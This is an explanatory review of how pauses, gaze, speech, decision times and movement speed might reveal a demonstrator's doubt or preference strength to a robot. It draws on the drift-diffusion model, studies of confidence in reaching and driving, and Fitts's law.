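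Where the person looks might help to separate the possible reasons for a pause. A person choosing between shelves would probably look from one to the other, a person worried about the brackets would look at them, and a person working in a tight gap would watch the mug and the kettle. Looking away from the cupboard altogether suggests an interruption, particularly if someone has just walked in.

Looking away can also be a sign of concentration. In *Automatic Detection of Reflective Thinking in Mathematical Problem Solving* (2018), two raters watched people work on mathematics problems without hearing them. One described a person who paused, looked "up and away", and then drew the answer with a finger. The raters' use of pauses is unsurprising because the definition of reflective thinking already mentioned tempo, but they noticed the averted gaze themselves. Similarly, a demonstrator who stares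 at the ceiling may be trying to remember which shelf is for mugs.

Equipment can also fail to detect where a worker is looking. *A Vision Based Framework* estimates attention mainly from head direction, which is enough to tell whether a worker is looking at the parts tray or the instructions. But a worker might look from one shelf to another just above it by moving only their eyes.

Observers can also consider whether there was anything to think about. Berke, Tenenbaum and colleagues propose in *Thinking about Thinking as Rational Computation* that people infer mental processes, such as distraction or remembering, by expecting others to use mental effort rationally. On this view, a demonstrator who stops on an open stretch with only one shelf ahead looks distracted, because thinking there would gain nothing. The inference fails if the demonstrator knows of a problem the observer can't see,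 such as a loose handle on the mug.

### What the demonstrator says

Speech can directly identify the source of uncertainty. "Which one?" points to uncertainty about the goal and "will that hold?" to uncertainty about the world, while "either's fine" suggests a weak preference. Less articulate sounds are harder to interpret. *Understanding the Uncertainty Loop of Human-Robot Interaction* (Leusmann, Wang and colleagues, 2023) lists filler words and hesitating among the ways people express uncertainty, but an "um" over the cupboard could accompany any of the four sources.

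Saran and colleagues recorded participants' voices to find out how much a robot could learn from their speech. They asked half the participants to narrate what they were doing and told the other half only that the robot could listen. Human annotators then marked each step of the task and each error, such as dropping an object or struggling to move the arm. They also labelled the accompanying speech as frustrated, surprised, encouraging, laughing, normal or broken by pauses.

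The researchers trained a program to decide, for one-second windows of the narrators' demonstrations, whether an error was happening and whether the person was carrying out a step or was between steps. They scored it with F1, a measure that rewards catching the real cases and avoiding false alarms; a perfect score is 1. These are the results for demonstrations with the robot's arm:

| Information given to the program | Errors, box | Errors, banana | Steps, box | Steps, banana |
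|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random guessing) | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Measured sound, such as pitch, loudness and word rate | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Annotators' speech labels | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Measured sound and speech labels | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Camera images | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.74 |

The high scores for errors depend on the annotators' labels. The annotators could see the camera footage and labelled speech in connection with errors they had identified, so the labels may reflect some of their knowledge of the errors. With measured sound alone, the program did only slightly better on errors than guessing. The researchers also split the windows at random between training and testing, so neighbouring seconds of one person's mistake could appear in both sets, and they reported the best of three runs. The scores probably overstate how well the program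 would do with a new demonstrator.

A quiet demonstrator may be having the most trouble. The narrators talked for 57% of the time during errors and 70% of the time otherwise. Saran and colleagues explain that people who were struggling with the arm often concentrated on that and stopped talking. The annotators heard no frustration from participants who had not been asked to narrate, even during errors.

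The program also learned to detect errors, which is a different task from detecting doubt. A person can be unsure which shelf to use and make no mistake, or drop a mug while knowing where it should go.

### What practice changes

Repeating the task should reduce pauses that come from an unfamiliar movement. Doubt about the brackets may also disappear once the shelf has held a mug, but doubt about the goal should last until somebody clarifies it.

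But people form habits. A guest who guesses "upper shelf" on the first run may repeat the guess on the next five without pausing, and still not know whether it is right. A pause that persists after practice is not necessarily a sign of doubt either, because the gap beside the kettle is as narrow on the tenth run as on the first. Saran and colleagues gave each participant a practice round with the robot's arm on their first task, but errors still took up about a fifth of the time in the recorded demonstrations with the arm.

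### Doubt about the goal or weak preference

Doubt about the goal and weak preference are the hardest pair to tell apart. Either can make the arm stop before the fork in its path and the eyes move from shelf to shelf, and an instruction ends the pause in both cases. Over repeated demonstrations, a person with either one might use each shelf about half the time.

Two people who hesitate between the same two shelves can differ in how much an answer would be worth to them. Suppose a guest believes that a mug belongs on one of the shelves, with a 50% chance for each. Let the right shelf be worth 10 and the wrong one 0. Choosing now has an expected value of 5, while finding out first guarantees 10, so the answer is worth 5. A person with no preference gets 10 from either shelf, so an answer is worth nothing. In both cases the two shelves have equal expected values, so a model that uses only the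 difference between the options gives the same result for both people.

Making one option better distinguishes the person with no preference from the guest. If the lower shelf is made handier, adding 1 to its value, the person with no preference takes it, gets 11, and has nothing left to think about. The guest would get 6 on average by taking it at once, but (10 + 11) / 2 = 10.5 by finding out first. Finding out is worth the difference of 4.5, so the guest still has good reason to wait. The lower shelf would need a bonus of 10 before the guest could safely ignore the question.

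A robot could also ask which shelf to use. "Either" suggests a weak preference and "I'm not sure" suggests doubt, although a polite guest may say "either" to avoid admitting they don't know. If the robot mistakes doubt for indifference and uses whichever shelf is easier, it loses 5 on average in the original example, while the opposite mistake leads it to ask one unnecessary question.

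## Why a close choice takes longer

People usually take longer to choose between two options when the options are close in value, because a small difference takes longer to detect than a large one. Someone who hardly minds which shelf a mug goes on would lose almost nothing by picking the wrong one, but they have to compare the shelves to find out that they are nearly equal.

Psychologists express this idea mathematically in the drift-diffusion model. It covers choices between two options, such as pressing one of two buttons, and predicts which one a person will choose and how long they will take.

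### A running tally of evidence

The model represents a decision as a tally that starts at zero. Considerations favouring the upper shelf add to the tally, and those favouring the lower shelf subtract from it. The person chooses the upper shelf when the tally reaches a threshold at +a, or the lower shelf when it reaches −a.

The tally moves through a combination of drift and random noise. The drift, v, is the tally's average change per second. It is proportional to how much more the person values the upper shelf, so it is large for a strong preference and zero for none. The noise arises because the thoughts that come to mind don't all favour the better option. By convention it has unit size, so after t seconds the noise alone would have scattered the tally with a standard deviation of √t. If v is 1, the drift contributes 0.25 in the first quarter of a second, while the noise has a standard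 deviation of 0.5. Noise therefore has the larger effect early on, but the effect of drift gradually becomes larger.

The threshold measures caution. A person with a high threshold waits for more evidence, which makes them slower and more consistent. For a positive drift, the model gives

P(better option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

mean decision time = (a / v) tanh(av)

The function tanh is close to its input when the input is small and levels off at 1 when it is large. As v approaches zero, the mean decision time approaches a². Here are three people choosing between the shelves, with time in seconds:

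| Person | Threshold a | Drift v | Chooses the better shelf | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hasty, strong preference | 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| Hasty, weak preference | 1 | 0.2 | 60% | 0.99 |
| Cautious, strong preference | 1.3 | 1 | 93% | 1.12 |

Of the two hasty people, the one with the weaker preference takes longer, as expected. But a threshold only 30% higher makes the cautious person the slowest of the three, despite a strong preference. An observer who judged by speed alone would think the cautious person's preference was the weakest.

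Individual decision times also vary a lot around these averages. For the hasty person, the standard deviation is 0.58 seconds with a strong preference and 0.80 seconds with a weak one, while the means differ by only 0.23 seconds. A single decision time is therefore weak evidence about preference strength, even when the observer knows the threshold.

The formula for choices is the noisy-choice model applied to two options. If the drift is k times the difference in value, the rationality parameter β equals 2ak. A high β can therefore mean that a person waits for more evidence (a larger a) or that they perceive differences in value more clearly (a larger k).

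### What time adds to choices

Suppose the same person makes the same choice many times. Code each choice as +1 for the upper shelf and −1 for the lower, and average them. Noise pushes the tally up as often as down, so its average value at the moment of decision is v times the mean decision time. But at that moment the tally is always at +a or −a, so its average is also a times the mean choice. Setting the two equal gives

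mean choice / mean decision time = v / a

This ratio is 1, 0.2 and 0.77 for the three people in the table. The formula for P lets us calculate only the product av from choices alone, so the ratio adds information.

Response time is most useful when preferences are strong. With a threshold of 1, a person with a drift of 2 picks the better option 98.2% of the time, and a person with a drift of 4 picks it 99.97% of the time, so telling them apart by their choices alone would take a great many questions. But the first person takes 0.48 seconds on average and the second takes 0.25, a difference that can be detected with far fewer questions.

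The ratio doesn't determine the scale of a person's values, because the threshold *a* is still unknown. A ratio of 1 fits a drift of 1 with a threshold of 1, or a drift of 2 with a threshold of 2. This is why the cautious person in the table has a ratio of 0.77 and the hasty one has a ratio of 1, although their preferences are equally strong. If a person's caution stays constant, the threshold cancels out when we compare their ratios, so a ratio twice as large means a preference twice as strong.

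In principle, an observer can also estimate v by combining the ratio v / a with the choice probabilities, which give av, since (v / a) × av = v². This requires enough repetitions for the person to sometimes choose the worse option. The estimate is still in units of that person's own noise, so an observer comparing how much two people value the upper shelf has to assume that the factor k is the same for both.

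### Time spent on things other than deciding

The formulas describe decision time, but experiments measure response time, which also includes non-decision time. In a button-press experiment, non-decision time is the fraction of a second needed to take in the options and move a finger. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, assume that it is constant for each person and available to the learning program. They also tested their method with raw response times, treating non-decision time as zero, and it performed about as well.

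That reassurance does not apply to a mug. Timing from "put the mug away" until the mug is on the shelf includes the reach, which took 4 seconds in the quick run. Adding 4 seconds to each decision lowers the ratio from 1 to 0.16 for the hasty person with a strong preference, and from 0.2 to 0.04 for the one with a weak preference. The strong preference still has the higher ratio because the delay is the same for both. But the 0.23-second difference between their mean decision times is less than 6% of the reach time, so a slightly slower reach could hide it.

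Delays that differ between tasks are a bigger problem. Suppose one choice is between two nearby hooks, with a 1-second reach, and another is between two distant shelves, with a 4-second reach. If a and v are both 1 in each task, the ratios are 0.43 and 0.16, so the second preference looks little more than a third as strong as the first. Timing from the prompt to the arm's first movement would exclude the reach, provided that the person decides before moving.

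### Ranking people by their response times

The model implies that we can infer people's preferences from their response times, but tiredness, boredom and distraction also affect those times. In *Revealed strength of preference*, Konovalov and Krajbich (2019) tested whether the link between preferences and response times is strong enough to be useful. They analysed experiments on gambling, waiting for money, and sharing money with a stranger.

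In one experiment, 61 people first chose between receiving nothing and a coin toss that could win them $12 or lose them $7.50. The choice depends on loss aversion, which is how much more heavily a person weighs losses than gains. Someone with a loss aversion of 1.6 is indifferent, because 1.6 × 7.50 = 12. Forty-four people refused the gamble, which shows only that their loss aversion is probably above 1.6.

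Konovalov and Krajbich predicted that the slower refusers would have loss aversion closer to 1.6. They estimated each person's loss aversion from all 30 choices, then compared the ranking by loss aversion with the ranking by response time on the first question. Among the refusers, the rank correlation was 0.43, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. Among the 17 people who accepted, it was 0.41, but with so few people that could be chance (p = 0.1). A single response time therefore helps distinguish the loss aversion of people who gave the same answer, though it leaves most of the variation in rank unexplained.

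Using a few more questions helps. In the other datasets, the researchers selected four to ten questions that most people answered the same way and kept only the people who gave the popular answer, so the choices gave no information about how these people differed. Across all the questions in each set, median response time had a rank correlation of 0.50 to 0.84 with preferences, in groups of 19 to 26 people.

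The researchers also asked whether response times could reveal people's preferences without the choices themselves. One response time isn't enough, because a quick answer could come from a strong preference either way, but a second question can show which option the person prefers. Suppose someone chooses between $25 today and $40 in two weeks, and the observer sees only how long they take. If the later offer then rises to $50, a person who already preferred to wait should answer faster, while a person who preferred the $25 should slow down. Making the lower shelf easier to reach works the same way.

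Konovalov and Krajbich tried this on people who had each answered dozens or hundreds of questions. Their most successful method used only the slowest tenth of a person's answers. For each of those questions, they calculated the preference that would make someone indifferent between the options, then averaged the results. These estimates correlated with estimates from choices at 0.44 to 0.71, somewhat better than estimates from fitting the drift-diffusion model to the times. The method works because noise can produce a fast answer at any strength of preference, but very slow answers are rare unless the options are close.

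People also reversed slow choices more often. When they saw the same gamble twice, the choices they reversed had taken a median of 2.36 seconds the first time, compared with 1.40 seconds for the choices they repeated. In the experiment on waiting for money, the figures were 1.36 and 1.17 seconds.

This is good evidence that a close choice takes longer, but the conditions were favourable. The options were clearly labelled amounts of money, the answers usually took 1 to 3 seconds, and most of the analyses compared many answers from each person. Konovalov and Krajbich warn that complexity, the size of the stakes and practice also affect response times. They also describe a competing view that slow answers come from careful reasoning and fast ones from intuition. Researchers might therefore disagree about whether a slow answer shows that the person is well informed or that they have no basis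 for choosing.

A long deliberation also doesn't show that the person has much to gain from it. *A rational model of people's inferences about others' preferences* (Gates, Callaway and colleagues, 2021) describes earlier experiments in which people had a fixed total time and earned money for each choice. Participants spent too long on close choices, where little was at stake, and earned more when the researchers cut those choices short.

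### How observers interpret a delay

Gates and colleagues tested whether people infer the strength of someone's preference from how long that person takes to choose. In their first experiment, participants watched videos of a person who uncovered two bowls, looked from one to the other, and reached into one. The reach came 3, 5, 7 or 9 seconds into the video. Participants then moved a slider to show how strongly they thought the person preferred one item to the other.

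The 415 people in the analysis took faster choices as a sign of stronger preferences. On a scale from 0 (neutral) to 50 (strongly prefers the chosen item), each extra second lowered the rating by 2.9 points, which made a difference of about 17 points between the fastest and slowest videos. Forty participants ignored the time and gave the maximum rating throughout.

In the second experiment, participants saw someone choose item A over B in 3 seconds and A over C in 9 seconds, then predicted what the person would choose between B and C. The choices alone don't help, since A won both times. But the slower choice suggests that C came closer to A than B did, so C should beat B. The 478 participants leaned toward C, but only by 8 points on a scale where 50 meant certainty. When the choices alone were enough to predict the answer, they leaned by 22 to 25 points.

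The researchers then told participants whether the chooser was feeling cautious or careless, to see if they would allow for the threshold. In three experiments with videos, text messages and short written descriptions, participants inferred a stronger preference when the chooser was cautious. This is correct under the model, because a cautious person needs more evidence to decide, so the same decision time implies a stronger preference. The model also implies that a delay should affect the judgement more when the chooser is cautious, but this effect was significant only with the text messages (p = 0.04). All three experiments had low statistical power to detect it.

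These findings are about observers, and because the researchers set the timing of the videos, there was no real preference for the observers to judge rightly or wrongly. In a separate study, *It’s not all about choices*, 46 people watched others divide money and tried to learn how generous they were. The observers learned something even when they saw only the response times, but they used those times far less well than they could have. When they saw the choices, they used them almost as well as possible.

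### Teaching machines to use response times

Several recent methods use response times to learn what people want. Li and colleagues start from the ratio of mean choice to mean decision time, which they calculate for each question. They assume that an option's value is a weighted sum of its features, and use linear regression to find the weights, up to the unknown factor a. To test the method, they estimated the model's parameters for real people in three datasets and simulated those people's answers. The program then had a limited time to find each simulated person's favourite option. It made fewer mistakes with response times than without them. The gains came mainly from questions where people had strong preferences. When preferences were weak, they found that response times added little information beyond the choices.

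In *Preference Learning with Response Time*, Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) extend the approach to neural networks and to data in which each question may appear only once. They correct for errors in the program's estimate of how long each question should take, so that moderate errors have little effect on the learned values. They prove that their method's error grows only polynomially with the size of the rewards, while the error of a method that uses only choices grows exponentially. Their largest test used about half a million generated images, but they simulated the response times with the drift-diffusion model, so the test shows how well the method works if people behave as the model predicts.

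*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) makes weaker assumptions. It uses response times only to rank each person's answers from fastest to slowest, and trains the program to assign larger differences in value to the faster ones. Someone who is slow at everything doesn't distort the results, because the method never compares times between people. On simulated data, it matched a choice-only method while using 61% to 83% as many answers.

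Kaufmann and colleagues also tried real response times, from 227 crowdworkers who had compared pairs of texts written by language models. The times were not a useful signal, and the method performed poorly. When the researchers replaced response time with the level of agreement among annotators, the method did better than the choice-only method by 3 percentage points on a standard test. They suspect the response times were uninformative because the workers also had to rate the texts on several qualities and justify their answers, so the times included much more than the decision. Robot demonstrations have the same problem, because most of the recorded time is spent doing the task.

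### When the choice is a movement

A button press marks the end of a decision, but people often start an arm movement before they have decided, as Wong and Haith's participants did when they aimed between two targets. The bowl choices in the videos by Gates and colleagues fall between these cases, because the chooser's hand moves only after several seconds of visible thinking. The researchers leave non-decision time out of their model.

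For the mug, the important point is the fork 40 centimetres along the path, where the routes to the two shelves separate. At 15 centimetres per second, the arm gets there after 2.67 seconds. Suppose that the person starts deciding when the arm starts moving, and stops at the fork only if they are still undecided. The drift-diffusion model then gives the chance of a stop for each of the three people in the earlier table:

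| Person | Chance of stopping at the fork |
|---|---|
| Hasty, strong preference | 1.4% |
| Hasty, weak preference | 4.5% |
| Cautious, strong preference | 5.6% |

Over 95% of the time, the person with the weak preference decides on the way and never stops, so a smooth demonstration is poor evidence of a strong preference. A stop favours a weak preference over a strong one by about three to one, but only if the observer knows the person is hasty. If the person might be cautious, a stop is no evidence of a weak preference.

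When the arm does stop, the pause can be shorter than the decision time. Someone who needs 3.5 seconds to decide would pause at the fork for only 0.83 seconds, because the first 2.67 seconds overlapped with the movement. The recording doesn't show whether someone who stops earlier, as in the halting run, began deciding at the prompt, at the start of the movement, or only when the arm stopped.

The mean choice is also missing, because the ratio needs averages over many repetitions of the same choice and one demonstration gives only one ending and one duration. Repeating the demonstration would provide more data, but after the first run the person may put the mug in the same place from memory. In the model, with this habit the tally starts closer to one threshold, so later decisions are faster even if the person's preference has not changed.

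## Whether confident people move faster

People who are still choosing between two shelves as they reach may move differently from people who have already decided. Psychologists study this by having people answer a question with a movement and rate their confidence that the answer was correct. Confidence differs from preference strength, since a guest can be sure that mugs belong on the upper shelf and not care where they go.

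### Changing course in mid-reach

In *Changing your mind*, Resulaj, Kiani and colleagues (2009) showed people moving dots and asked whether the dots were drifting left or right. People answered by moving a handle about 20 centimetres to a target on the left or right. The dots vanished as soon as the hand moved, so people saw nothing new during the reach. Most reaches went directly to a target, but in some the hand set off towards one target and then veered to the other.

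This seems paradoxical, as Resulaj and colleagues acknowledge, because anyone with enough information to make a better decision should have used it the first time. The explanation is that what people see takes time to affect their decision, so their last glimpse of the dots has its effect only after the hand has started to move. Yeung and Summerfield (2012), in *Metacognition in human decision-making*, describe findings that fit this account. People switched from wrong to right more often than from right to wrong. Switches also tended to happen when the dots had favoured the first choice early on and the other choice just before the hand moved.

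The drift-diffusion model shows why corrections can outnumber new mistakes. With a threshold of 1 and a drift of 1, a person's first choice is right 88% of the time. Suppose 0.4 seconds of evidence is still being processed when the hand starts moving, and the person switches if it moves the total evidence to the other side of zero. They correct 17% of their wrong choices and reverse only 1.3% of their right ones. Right choices are more than seven times as common as wrong ones, but corrections still occur in 2.0% of all trials, compared with 1.2% for new mistakes.

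Burk, Ingram and colleagues (2014) found in *Motor Effort Alters Changes of Mind in Sensorimotor Decision Making* that the effort of turning also affects these changes of mind, so rates measured with a light handle may not apply to a heavy robot arm.

People also change course without time pressure. In *Evidence accumulation in the pre-supplementary motor area and insula drives confidence*, hospital patients answered with a computer mouse while the evidence stayed on the screen, and they switched in about 10% of trials. In *Changes-of-mind in the absence of new post-decision evidence*, Atiya, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2020) observed switches mostly when people's initial response had been slow, and suspect a different mechanism.

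The delayed-glimpse explanation applies only to split-second changes, as National Geographic's *Why people change their minds at the last second* points out. It can't account for the stop in the mug demonstration, which comes two seconds after the arm starts moving. By then, a person who is still undecided must be thinking, remembering or looking at something new.

### Moving a marble

If people can start moving before they have finished deciding, doubt might also slow their movements. Patel, Fleming and Kilner tested this in *Inferring subjective states through the observation of actions* (2012). Participants saw two images in quick succession, each showing six striped patches in a ring. In one image, a single patch had a stronger contrast than the others. Participants picked up a marble and placed it in the left hole if they thought that patch was in the first image, or in the right hole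 if they thought it was in the second. They then used their other hand to rate their confidence from 1 to 6. Nobody told them how fast to move the marble.

Easier questions would make people more accurate and more confident, so the researchers kept adjusting the difficulty. They weakened the contrast one step after two correct answers in a row and strengthened it one step after any wrong answer. The difficulty settles where a step in either direction is equally likely. If p is the chance of a correct answer, this happens when p² = 0.5, so the procedure keeps everyone near 71% correct.

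The researchers recruited 17 people. Two of them only did the task on camera, and two others misunderstood the instructions, which left 13 for the analysis. These 13 did 50 trials each, and the researchers discarded the first ten along with any movement longer than 6 seconds.

Movement time fell as confidence rose. Response time also fell, but the time until people picked up the marble fell more steeply, and the time until they placed it in the hole fell more steeply still. The movement therefore added information about confidence beyond that in the delay before it.

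Movement time includes any stop on the way, so someone who held the marble over the holes for a second would count as slow even if they otherwise moved quickly. *The expression of decision and learning variables in movement patterns* links confidence to pausing, speed and how directly the hand moved. The movement revealed less about the decision once people had chosen and were returning to the starting point.

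Participants rated their confidence after placing the marble, so they may have noticed that they were slow and concluded that they were unsure. *Does decision confidence reflect effort?* provides some evidence against this. People in that study responded slightly faster when the response required force, but were no more confident.

### Judging confidence from a video

Patel and colleagues then asked the same 13 people to watch clips of the two who had been filmed, called actors. Each actor had done 200 trials, and the researchers left out the ten that lasted more than 6 seconds, leaving 390 clips. Every clip began 0.3 seconds before the hand moved, so observers couldn't use the actor's response time as a clue. After each clip, the observers rated how confident the actor felt.

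Observers gave faster movements higher confidence ratings, and the relationship was statistically significant for 12 of the 13 observers. Their ratings also correlated with the confidence the actors had reported.

The observers appeared to judge the actors' confidence by comparing the actors' speed with their own. Ten of the 13 observers rated the actors as more confident, on average, than they had been themselves, and eight of these ten had moved more slowly than the actors. The other three rated the actors as less confident, and all three had moved faster. If speed were irrelevant, 11 or more of the 13 would fit this pattern only about 1% of the time.

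But the pattern could arise without any such comparison, because people who were less confident in the marble task also tended to be slower. If every observer gave the actors an average rating of 4, an observer whose own confidence averaged 3 would have rated the actors as more confident than themselves, and would probably also be slow. Stronger evidence is that observers whose own confidence was closely tied to their speed also relied more on speed when they rated the actors, which explained 37% of the variation among observers. Patel and colleagues accept that observers might instead have learned the link between speed and confidence by watching other people.

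If people do use their own speed as a baseline, a robot would need a substitute. Earlier recordings of the same demonstrator could show whether a four-second reach is slow for that person.

Observers could tell the actors' correct decisions from wrong ones better than chance, but the actors were significantly better at judging their own. The researchers measured this with the AUROC, which here is the chance that a random correct decision gets a higher confidence rating than a random wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Averaging the observers' ratings, after correcting for each person's tendency to rate high or low, gave a higher score than any single observer achieved.

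Macerollo, Bose and colleagues (2015), in *Linking differences in action perception with differences in action execution*, showed the same 390 clips to 69 people, 32 of them healthy and 37 with disorders that affect movement, such as Parkinson's disease. None of them knew what task the actors were doing. All of them rated faster movements as more confident, and the relationship was significant for 67. People evidently associate speed with confidence even when they don't know what the decision is about.

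The evidence that people use their own speed as a baseline was weaker this time. The researchers timed each observer moving the marble 20 times, then checked whether quicker people were more sensitive to differences in the actors' speed. They found no significant relationship across all the clips (p = 0.07). They did find one in the fastest half of the clips, where slower observers should have the most trouble because the movements are least like their own, but it explained only 14% of the variation. They tested this half after the full set, so the result needs repeating.

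Observers can do better when they have more information. *Comparing self- and hetero-metacognition in the absence of verbal communication* (Vuillaume, Martin and colleagues, 2020) tested 48 women in pairs. One woman heard two tones and pressed a key to indicate which was higher, while the other sat nearby and guessed how confident she was. Each observer heard the tones too in one condition, and in the other wore a soundproof headset but could still see how long the answer took. The researchers concluded that people can judge another person's confidence as accurately as their own.

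This is compatible with the poorer performance in the marble study, because Patel and colleagues had removed the response times and didn't show their observers the images. Vuillaume and colleagues add that when observers couldn't hear the tones, they may have been reporting how fast the other woman was rather than how confident she seemed. Their study provides no evidence about the speed of a reach, because the answer was a key press.

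### Moving towards a joint decision

Confidence can also slow a person down. In *Action-based confidence sharing and collective decision making*, Coucke, Heinrich and colleagues (2024) seated groups of two to four people around a touchscreen, with cardboard barriers that let them see only one another's arms. The screen briefly showed four striped patches, one at a different angle. Each person privately recorded which patch they thought was different and how confident they were. They then dragged circles across the screen, and the trial ended when everyone had reached the same target.

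A confident person's answer was more likely to become the group's answer, though confidence had less influence in larger groups. The groups were more accurate than their average member, but only 11 of 44 outperformed their best member.

The researchers then examined trials in which the group ended up at the correct target. People who had privately chosen that target approached it faster than those who hadn't, and the confident ones were fastest. People who had been confident in a wrong target were slowest. A confident person's speed therefore depends on whether they agree with where they are going. If a demonstrator is sure that mugs belong on the lower shelf but is told to use the upper one, they may move slowly, and a robot could mistake their disagreement for doubt.

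People who had chosen the correct target approached it differently, almost from the start, from how others approached the wrong one. An additional effect of confidence appeared only between about 2 and 5 seconds into the trial. By then the group members had been watching one another's hands, so some may have been holding their position to persuade the others. Their slowness would then be partly a signal to the group, unlike the slowness of someone working alone.

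### Turning left across traffic

Bontje and Zgonnikov (2024), in *How Sure is the Driver?*, looked for the same effects in a more realistic task. Seventeen people drove through a simulated town where traffic kept to the right, so a left turn meant crossing the path of oncoming cars. At each junction, drivers stopped behind a truck, and when it pulled away they saw an oncoming car 70 or 90 metres off that would arrive in 5.5 or 6.5 seconds. They pressed one button if they had decided to go first and another if they had decided to wait. After the turn, they rated their confidence in the decision from 1 to 5.

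The researchers had several predictions about what would accompany higher confidence:

| Prediction for more confident decisions | Result |
|---|---|
| The driver presses the button sooner | Held, whether they went or waited |
| The car reaches a higher top speed | Not supported |
| The car is faster on average than in the driver's other turns | Not supported |
| The car's speed stays closer to the driver's usual pattern | Not supported |
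| The car passes closer to the centre of the junction | Held when the driver went first |
| The car is closer to the centre on average than in the driver's other turns | Not supported |
| The car's distance from the centre stays closer to the driver's usual pattern | Held when the driver went first |

When drivers went first, their confidence was about 0.74 points lower for each extra second before the button press. No speed measure showed a comparable effect within drivers. Speed and confidence were weakly linked when the researchers compared each turn with the average for the whole group. They attribute this to differences between drivers, since those who gave higher ratings also tended to drive slightly faster.

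The paper reports more corner-cutting after confident decisions in one passage and less in another. By its definition, cutting the corner takes the car further from the centre of the junction. Drivers passed closer to the centre after confident decisions, so they cut the corner less.

The oncoming car may explain why drivers' speed did not reveal their confidence. A driver who goes first and then has doubts has reason to accelerate, which could cancel out any slowing from the doubt. The timing of the confidence ratings could also have weakened the link between speed and confidence. The model that best fitted the ratings assumed that drivers kept weighing the evidence for a second after pressing the button, so the ratings may not reflect how they felt when the turn began. *A common mechanism underlies changes of mind about decisions and confidence* (van den Berg, Anandalingam and colleagues,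 2016) avoided this delay by having people report their choice and confidence at the same time.

### Grip force and the value of the options

The marble and driving tasks involved judgements that could be wrong. Smith and Peters (2022), in *Motor response vigour and visual fixation patterns reflect subjective valuation*, studied preferences instead, and measured force, whereas the other studies measured speed. Forty people each made 192 choices between a smaller sum immediately (€10 or €20) and a larger sum later. They looked at the option they wanted and squeezed a handle to select it. The researchers had told them that it didn't matter how hard they squeezed.

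Smith and Peters expected a weaker squeeze when the options were close. They measured closeness as decision conflict, which is highest when the noisy-choice model gives each option a 50% chance. Grip force showed no clear relationship with conflict. The Bayes factor comparing the evidence for a positive relationship with the evidence for a negative one was 0.95. A value of 1 favours neither, so the question remains open. A measure of conflict from the drift-diffusion model showed no link with grip force either.

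People gripped harder when the difference in value between the options was larger, with a Bayes factor of about 80 in favour of a positive relationship.

These results may seem contradictory, since the model calculates conflict from the difference in value. Smith and Peters suggest that both can be true because conflict levels off when the difference is large. For example, if β is 0.4 per euro, the noisy-choice model gives these probabilities:

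| Difference in value | Chance of choosing the less valued option |
|---|---|
| €0 | 50% |
| €2 | 31% |
| €10 | 1.8% |
| €20 | 0.03% |

Between €10 and €20 the difference in value doubles, but conflict barely falls because it is already near its minimum. If grip force rises mainly over this range, the difference in value will predict it but conflict won't. The averages fit this explanation. People used 21.9% of their maximum force in the group of choices with the lowest conflict, and between 21.0% and 21.4% in the other four groups. Grip force might therefore help distinguish an easy choice from a very easy one, but it would be little use for detecting a close one.

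Grip force was even more strongly related to the combined value of the two options. This suggests people may squeeze harder when both options are attractive, even if they find it hard to choose between them. The experiment can't fully separate the effect of combined value from that of the difference in value, because raising the later payment increased the first and often the second. Smith and Peters added both analyses after the planned measures of conflict had shown no link.

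### The size of the effect

Even when people answer by reaching, the speed of the reach may not show how difficult the decision was. *Perceptual decisions interfere more with eye movements than with reach movements* reports that peak reach speed did not vary with evidence strength, and the data favoured no effect by about ten to one. Patel and colleagues may have found a link because they measured the whole movement time, which includes stops and corrections.

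Even when peak speed differs, the difference can be small. In *Saccade metrics reflect decision-making dynamics during urgent choices* (Seideman, Stanford and Salinas, 2018), three monkeys chose between coloured spots by looking at them. When the monkeys had time to see the colours, their eye movements were about 5% faster for correct choices than for wrong ones. The study had nearly 37,000 trials, which made a difference this small easier to detect.

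If doubt slowed a person's arm by the same 5%, a four-second trip to the shelf would take 4.2 seconds. Suppose the person's speed also varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 10%, for reasons unrelated to confidence. A confident run would then be faster than a doubtful one only 64% of the time. Comparing the averages of 16 runs of each kind would raise this to 92%, but few people would put away a mug 32 times and report their confidence after each run.

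People in a hurry can also look confident. In *Movement characteristics impact decision-making and vice versa*, participants were instructed to decide faster in some blocks of trials than in others, and took a median of 1.0 seconds instead of 1.8. The quicker decisions were correct 71% of the time, compared with 86% for the slower ones. Participants also tapped faster after the quick decisions, although they gained nothing by it. A demonstrator who is late for a train may likewise move the mug quickly to a shelf they have hardly thought about.

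All these links hold on average, and the most useful ones come from comparing many trials by the same person. The researchers also knew what each person was deciding and when the question appeared. A robot with one recording of a stranger has no other movements by that person to compare it with, and may not know which decision the person is unsure about. The person could be confident that mugs go on the upper shelf but move slowly because they don't trust its brackets.

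## Slow movement without uncertainty

A demonstrator can know which shelf a mug belongs on, trust the shelf's brackets, have no other doubts, and still move slowly. The space may be narrow, the mug may feel heavy, or the demonstrator may see no reason to hurry. Some people are also slow at almost everything.

### Small targets

People take longer to reach targets that are small or far away. Fitts's law describes how much longer:

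MT = c + d log₂(2D/W)

MT is the movement time, D is the distance to the centre of the target, and W is the target's width. The logarithm is called the index of difficulty and is measured in bits. Doubling the distance or halving the width adds one bit. Researchers estimate the constants c and d from measured times, and d is the extra time each bit takes.

A 30-centimetre reach to a target 6 centimetres wide has an index of difficulty of log₂(60/6) = log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. If the target is only 0.6 centimetres wide, the index is log₂(60/0.6) = log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits. With c at 0.2 seconds and d at 0.15 seconds per bit, the first reach takes 0.70 seconds and the second takes 1.20. The second reach takes 71% longer, even though the person knows exactly where both targets are and which one they want.

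*Trajectory formation principles are the same after mild or moderate stroke* points out that the constants differ between people and between devices. *The Investigation of Laparoscopic Instrument Movement Control and Learning Effect* uses a slightly different index, log₂(D/W + 1), and estimates that d is 0.14 to 0.37 seconds per bit for a hand-held surgical instrument. With that index and those values, switching from the wide target to the narrow one would add 0.4 to 1.1 seconds. Even this range may be too narrow, because the formula explained only 40% of the variation in the average times.

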